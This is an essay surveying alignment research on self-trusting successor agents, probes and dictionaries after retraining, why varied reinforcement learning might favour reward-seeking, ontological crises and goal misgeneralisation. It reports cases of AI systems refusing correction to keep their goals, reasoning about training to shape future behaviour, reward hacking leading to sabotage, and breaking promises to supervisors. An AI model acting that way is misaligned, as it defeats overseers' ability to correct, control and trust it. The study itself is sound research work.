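Suppose the warehouse robot takes an action only if it can prove from a set of axioms, T, that the action is safe. Its engineers offer it a faster controller that follows the same rule with the same axioms. Switching controllers is also an action, so the robot must first prove from T that switching is safe. The obvious argument is that the new controller will act only when T proves an action safe, and whatever T proves is true, so everything the new controller does will be safe.

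The middle step fails because, by Löb's theorem, the robot can prove "if T proves this action safe, then it is safe" only for actions it can already prove safe. It could work through all the new controller's decisions in advance, but then it would be doing the new controller's computation itself and would gain nothing from the upgrade.

The argument does work if the robot starts with stronger axioms than its successor. Let T₀ be the basic axioms, and build each stronger set by adding a statement of trust in the one below:

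> Tₙ₊₁ = Tₙ + "whatever Tₙ proves is true"

A robot that uses T₃ can approve a controller that uses T₂, which can approve one that uses T₁, which can approve one that uses T₀, but the chain stops there. A chain that starts at T₁₀₀ is longer but still ends. Each generation also has to reason from weaker axioms than the last, although a successor is usually meant to reason better.

In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), Yudkowsky and Herreshoff gave two ways to construct an endless sequence of agents, each of which can justify activating the next, without their deductive power ever falling below a set level. They thought these methods only partly addressed the underlying puzzle, and they left open what rule a self-modifying agent should follow if it reasons with probabilities.

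According to the same 2013 paper on paradoxes, delegating is harder than deciding because an agent considering one action has to accept one judgement, whereas an agent handing over control has to endorse every judgement its successor might ever make. The difficulty also affects agents other than MIRI's robots. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once an agent can form sentences about its own reasoning. Most models of agency in game theory, computer science and philosophy use one of these logics. The paper offers two replacements that avoid the problem.

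A successor that is smarter than its builder adds another difficulty, because the builder can't foresee what it will do. Soares and Fallenstein called reasoning about such a successor Vingean reflection, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Anyone who could predict every move of a chess program would play as well as the program. But a spectator who can't predict its moves can still be confident that it will win, and a builder needs similar confidence that a successor will be safe. Demski and Garrabrant compare this problem to a royal succession, or to setting up an organisation that will keep to its purpose. They add that the builder may not fully understand its own goals, so it can't simply write them down for its successor.

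Nobody today trains a language model by having the old version prove that the new one is safe, so the Löbian obstacle does not arise in that form. It might never arise for a system whose basic way of learning stays fixed while its knowledge grows. But the developers of such a system still have to decide whether to trust a new version whose individual decisions they can't foresee, which puts them in much the same position as the spectator at the chess match.

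### From proofs to probabilities

In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues at MIRI gave a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. It works like a market in which a ticket for each statement pays $1 if the statement is true, and the ticket's price is the statement's probability. The algorithm sets prices so that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can win an unlimited sum while risking a limited one. A trader could keep profiting from a pattern that the prices failed to reflect, so the prices must eventually reflect it. For instance, the algorithm learns to price "this distant digit of π is a 7" at about 10 cents long before it could calculate the digit.

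A trader could also profit if the prices were going to move in a predictable direction. That gives the method a kind of trust in its own future beliefs. Say it puts a claim at 0.7 today, and expects that after more computing it will put the claim at 0.9 (with probability 2/3) or 0.3 (with probability 1/3):

> 2/3 × 0.9 + 1/3 × 0.3 = 0.7

If the method learned only that its later probability for a claim would be 0.9, it would move to about 0.9 at once, even without the reason for the change. Löb's theorem does not prevent this, because the method asserts only that its later beliefs will be right about as often as their probabilities suggest, not that they will be true.

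This solved a large part of the problem of trusting a better-informed successor's beliefs, but only in theory. The guarantees hold in the long run, with no useful limit on how long that takes, and the algorithm is far too slow to use. The guarantees also don't cover what the successor wants, and an agent with excellent beliefs could use them for harmful ends.

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) turns to actions. Stuart Armstrong noticed in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, but he did not show that such agents would tile. The paper sketches proofs that some do. Its agents maximise expected utility under versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before it saw its evidence.

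*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unsigned technical note, says the theorem assumes that the agent starts with coherent beliefs and knows all their logical consequences. This removes much of the difficulty of Vingean reflection, since such an agent can work out what its successor will choose. The note then weakens the assumption and finds that errors add to the final result without growing. If the warehouse robot's errors about its future choices were worth at most 0.5 points, no change to itself would look more than 0.5 points better than staying as it was. The error would have to shrink towards zero as the robot learned, and the note does not show that it would.

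Löb's theorem no longer looks like a fatal obstacle, but no proof yet covers a limited agent building a more intelligent one.

Even a complete solution would guarantee only that a goal lasts, not that it is good. Yudkowsky's AI with three goals refuses correction because refusing keeps all three intact. Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, found similar reasoning in a language model. The model occasionally reasoned that a bad action might be reinforced, making similar actions more likely later, and took this into account. Nobody had prompted it to, and the tasks did not mention training. The goals it was protecting appeared to be the ones its developers wanted. A model with worse goals could use the same reasoning to behave well during training so that training would not change those goals.

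### Probes and dictionaries after retraining

Tools built to inspect a trained network may stop working after the network is retrained. A linear probe, for example, measures a network's activity along a fixed direction. If retraining rotates the direction that represents "person" by 60 degrees, the probe picks up only half the signal, since cos 60° is 0.5. At 90 degrees it picks up nothing, and an inspector might wrongly conclude that the network no longer represents people.

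In one experiment, a probe lasted better than the behaviour it was meant to track. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) follows a fondness for owls through three lineages of models. The researchers trained the first model on text about owls. The next ten generations learned only from numbers, through which one model can pass a trait to another without mentioning it. A keyword search found the trait in 100 of 180 answers from the first of these generations and 38 of 180 from the tenth. It found none in 300 answers from the original model, which had not been trained on owls.

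The probe still gave a positive reading on every prompt in the tenth generation. Its strength was between 0.47 and 0.58, depending on the layer, compared with 0.21 for the keyword search on the same scale. This is encouraging because the trait by then appeared in answers to only 6 to 9 of the 20 prompts in each lineage, and someone who tested a few of the other prompts would have missed it. But the relationship between the reading and the behaviour had changed, so an engineer who used the first generation's results to convert probe readings into a rate of owl-related answers would have overestimated the rate in the tenth.

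A company may also replace its model with a larger one. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) moved probes from a model with 70 million parameters to one with 160 million, using a learned translation between the two models' activity. Most probes worked reasonably well without retraining, but those for computer code and for identifying languages did not. Retraining these probes on the same features restored their performance, so the features still contained the information. But retraining a probe requires labelled examples, which are much harder to find for an intention to deceive than for French or German.

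Feature dictionaries, such as those that sparse autoencoders learn, have a related weakness. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) applies a base model's dictionary to several fine-tuned versions, which makes them comparable because each of the 4,096 entries refers to the same direction in every version. But if fine-tuning taught the model a new concept, the old dictionary has no entry for it, and the concept may appear as a misleading mixture of familiar ones. Engineers could watch for this by measuring how much of the network's activity the dictionary fails to reconstruct.

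Comparing the network before and after training can reveal changes that nobody thought to look for. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared models' activity on the first few tokens of random text before and after fine-tuning, subtracting the earlier activity from the later. Adding this difference back to a model's activity made the model write text resembling its fine-tuning data, even though the random text was unrelated to the subject. These models were fine-tuned on one narrow subject, whereas an ordinary update covers thousands, so its traces would presumably be harder to separate.

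There is less evidence about knowledge confined to one part of a model. Shilov and colleagues deleted such knowledge of biology from their model, but further training eventually restored it, so deletion delays relearning but doesn't prevent it.

An inspection that predicts how a network will change can still be useful after the change. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) took relations that models had already learned, such as which continent a place is in, and gave each answer an arbitrary label, for example "crab" for Europe and "zebra" for Asia. They trained a model to answer "crab" for Paris, without explaining the rule, and tested whether it would also answer "crab" for Munich.

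The model was more likely to generalise if a linear probe could read the continent from its activity before this training began. Across 70 relations, the probe's accuracy correlated with later generalisation at between 0.87 and 0.92 in each of 11 models. The correlation was still 0.70 to 0.82 after Mehri and Schütze controlled for how well the model could recall the original facts, the number of examples and answers, and how common the subjects were in pretraining text. When a model got a label wrong, the probe's top guesses also predicted its mistake better than the original model's own top answers did.

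This could be useful for safety. If a probe can easily read "no supervisor is present" from a model, a habit the model learns in a few unsupervised situations may well spread to other unsupervised situations. Mehri and Schütze did not study this, and they did not test whether their probes still worked after the fine-tuning. Until someone shows that a tool still works after a given kind of training, engineers would be wise to recheck it on cases with known answers after every round.

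### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

It would be better to know in advance which traits a round of training will strengthen. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and co-authors from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for predicting this, called Trait Selection Decomposition. The framework describes the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning, and the researchers checked it on a range of models and training methods. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

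A simple example shows why this could happen. Suppose a system gets 10,000 practice runs. If they all take place in one environment, the system can practice a trick that works only there in all 10,000. If the developers spread the runs evenly over 1,000 environments, it can practice each local trick in only ten. Working out what the grader wants is useful in every environment, so the system can still practice that habit in all 10,000 runs.

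An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, makes the competition explicit:

> expected reward = p × R + (1 − p) × L

Here p is how often the model reasons about reward, R is its average reward when it does, and L is its average reward when it doesn't. Training raises p as long as R is greater than L. If p is 0.01, R is 0.8 and L is 0.5, the expected reward is 0.503, and the model would do much better by reasoning about reward more often. But L also rises with practice. In a single environment, L may catch up with R before p has risen much, and training then stops raising p.

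Adding training environments speeds up the learning of any behavior that transfers between them. If reward-seeking transfers and local skills mostly don't, reward-seeking outcompetes those skills once there are enough environments. A model that starts out seeking reward less often needs more environments for this to happen. In the *Physics of RL* simulations, each tenfold drop in the starting rate of reward-seeking multiplies the required number of environments by roughly the same factor.

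The toy model trains until improvement stops, an important difference from van der Weij's prediction, which fixes the amount of compute. It also assumes that reward-seeking earns more reward at first, transfers at least as well as other skills, and is either fully present or absent in each attempt. Its author advises against taking the details too seriously.

Many harmless things also transfer well, such as arithmetic, an example given by one commenter on the toy model. Doing what the user intended is also useful in nearly every environment, and wherever the grader is accurate, training rewards it as much as reward-seeking. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of several related motivations that training could favour equally, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise. Developers may be able to encourage better motivations with inoculation prompting,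 which means telling a model during training that some unwanted behaviour is acceptable there, so that it doesn't learn the behaviour as a general habit.

The evidence from real training runs is mixed. Højmark and colleagues point to earlier findings that o3 reasoned more and more about its grader over the same training run in which it came to side with the grader. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated their experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was one person's course project, and Olmo's training may have been too different from o3's for a fair comparison, but the result does count against the idea that reinforcement learning always produces reward-seekers. An inspector's approval of an early version of o3 would not have been valid for later versions, but for Olmo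 it would have been, at least on this measure.

### Goals whose concepts no longer fit

Learning can also cause problems for a goal without changing it. An agent may replace its world model with a better one while its goal still refers to things that exist only in the old model. Peter de Blanc named this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011).

Suppose the warehouse robot's first world model recognises two kinds of moving obstacle, people and vehicles, and its objective subtracts 100 points for hitting a person and 20 for hitting a vehicle. A new world model instead represents objects by their shape, speed and weight, and can distinguish a forklift with a driver in its open cab from an empty one. The robot now needs a penalty for hitting the driver, but its objective doesn't specify one.

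De Blanc proposed translating between the models. He looked for a mapping under which the old and new models agreed as closely as possible about how things behave, and then used it to carry the scores across. A driver in a cab moves much like a vehicle, so the mapping might match this new object to "vehicle" with a weight of 0.9 and to "person" with a weight of 0.1:

> new score = 0.9 × (−20) + 0.1 × (−100) = −28

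The translation produces a precise but unacceptable figure. It matches things by how they behave, not by why the owners cared about them, so it preserves the old model's blind spot along with its goal. The owners would want the figure to be close to −100, but nobody could derive that from the two world models and the old scores alone.

Armstrong called a broader version of the problem "model splintering". Features that always go together in one setting can appear separately in another, and a concept that relied on the combination then has no clear meaning. In the robot's warehouse, everyone on foot wears an orange vest and stands upright. In another, a visitor in a grey coat crouches to tie a shoelace, and an orange vest hangs on a trolley. The robot's world model has not changed, but its concept of a person now gives conflicting results.

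Armstrong wanted systems to notice when this happens and then act cautiously or ask people what they meant. That seems feasible for the vest. If vests and upright figures coincided in 99.9% of the training images but coincide in only 80% of today's, a simple counter could raise an alarm. The counter would not help a robot whose training had merged people and pallets into "five-second obstacles", because that robot doesn't represent them as separate features it could compare.

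### Running past the coin

The classic experiment on goals that fail in a new setting used CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level, still dodging obstacles skilfully. The agent had kept its abilities but was using them for something other than the coin, which is called goal misgeneralisation. The robot that delivered crates to blue doors was an invented example of this.

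Placing the coin at random in a small share of the training levels made the mistake much rarer. Variety helps because it makes "go right" a worse strategy than "get the coin", but it does not protect against a model that seeks reward itself. Varied training therefore removes goals that depend on accidents of the training environment, and may make the kind that worried van der Weij and colleagues more likely.

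Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that learned one or more tasks in turn, comparing over 100 training sequences in over 250 unfamiliar environments. They found that salient features, the ones that stand out, drive how goals generalise. This fits CoinRun, where the end of a level is larger and appears more regularly than a coin. Developers can use this finding to guess what an agent may have learned to pursue, though a feature that stands out to a network may not stand out to a person.

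Large language models can also behave well in one kind of situation and badly in another. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), by MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a model that learned to cheat on the company's own coding tasks and then began to misbehave in other ways, including attempts at sabotage. After the researchers gave it standard safety training with chat-like prompts, it behaved well in chat-like tests but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Anyone who inspected only its conversations would have missed the problem. More varied safety training fixed much of it, as did preventing the cheating.

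### What a fixed interface keeps fixed

Supporters of separate modules can answer some of these problems. Engineers can keep the objective in its own file, prevent training from changing it, and check before every shift that the file is identical to the one they approved. The 2013 paper on paradoxes mentions a similar restriction on which parts of its own code a machine may rewrite. LeCun's built-in costs would also stay fixed.

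This does keep the file the same, but the goal also depends on what the world model's outputs mean. Suppose the robot has a safety rule that forbids it to enter an aisle when the world model's "person" output is above 0.1. At first this output is the chance that somebody is in the aisle. In a busy aisle it is 0.2, so the robot stays out. The engineers then retrain the world model on collision records so that it predicts accidents better. Workers nearly always jump out of the way, so the output drifts towards the chance that somebody will be hit, and falls to 0.03. The rule has not changed and the new predictions are accurate, but the robot now drives into the busy aisle and workers have to jump out of its way.

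In the o3 experiments, Højmark and colleagues taught two copies of the same late version different things about the grader and OpenAI's leadership. One copy then mostly kept its promise to a supervisor, while the other mostly broke it. If both copies had the same goal, as the experiment was designed to ensure, their different beliefs about the grader were enough to produce opposite conduct, so a developer who had checked o3's goal and kept it fixed would not have kept its behaviour fixed.

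Separate modules still make the robot's fault much easier to catch. Because "person" is a named output, the engineers can keep 500 pictures of occupied aisles and run them through every new world model. If the output was above 0.1 for 495 of them in the old model but only 310 in the new one, its meaning has shifted, and they can reject the update. In a network trained end to end, they would first have to find the representation of a person again. Formal checks are also quick to repeat. Whenever somebody edits the model in the red-light example, a checking program can go through its eight states again in moments, while Gao and colleagues would need another three days for their circuits.

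The 500 pictures test only situations that somebody has photographed. If none of them shows a driver in an open cab, the new model can pass with a perfect score and still treat drivers as vehicles. The engineers could freeze the world model as well, and "person" would then keep its meaning as long as the robot's warehouse stayed the same. But the robot would also keep using the old collision figures after the workers changed their routes. As a compromise, the engineers could let the world model learn and keep the original detector running beside it, with the robot stopping whenever the two disagree about whether someone is there. This would protect people the old detector could recognise, but the robot would stop more often as the new model improved.
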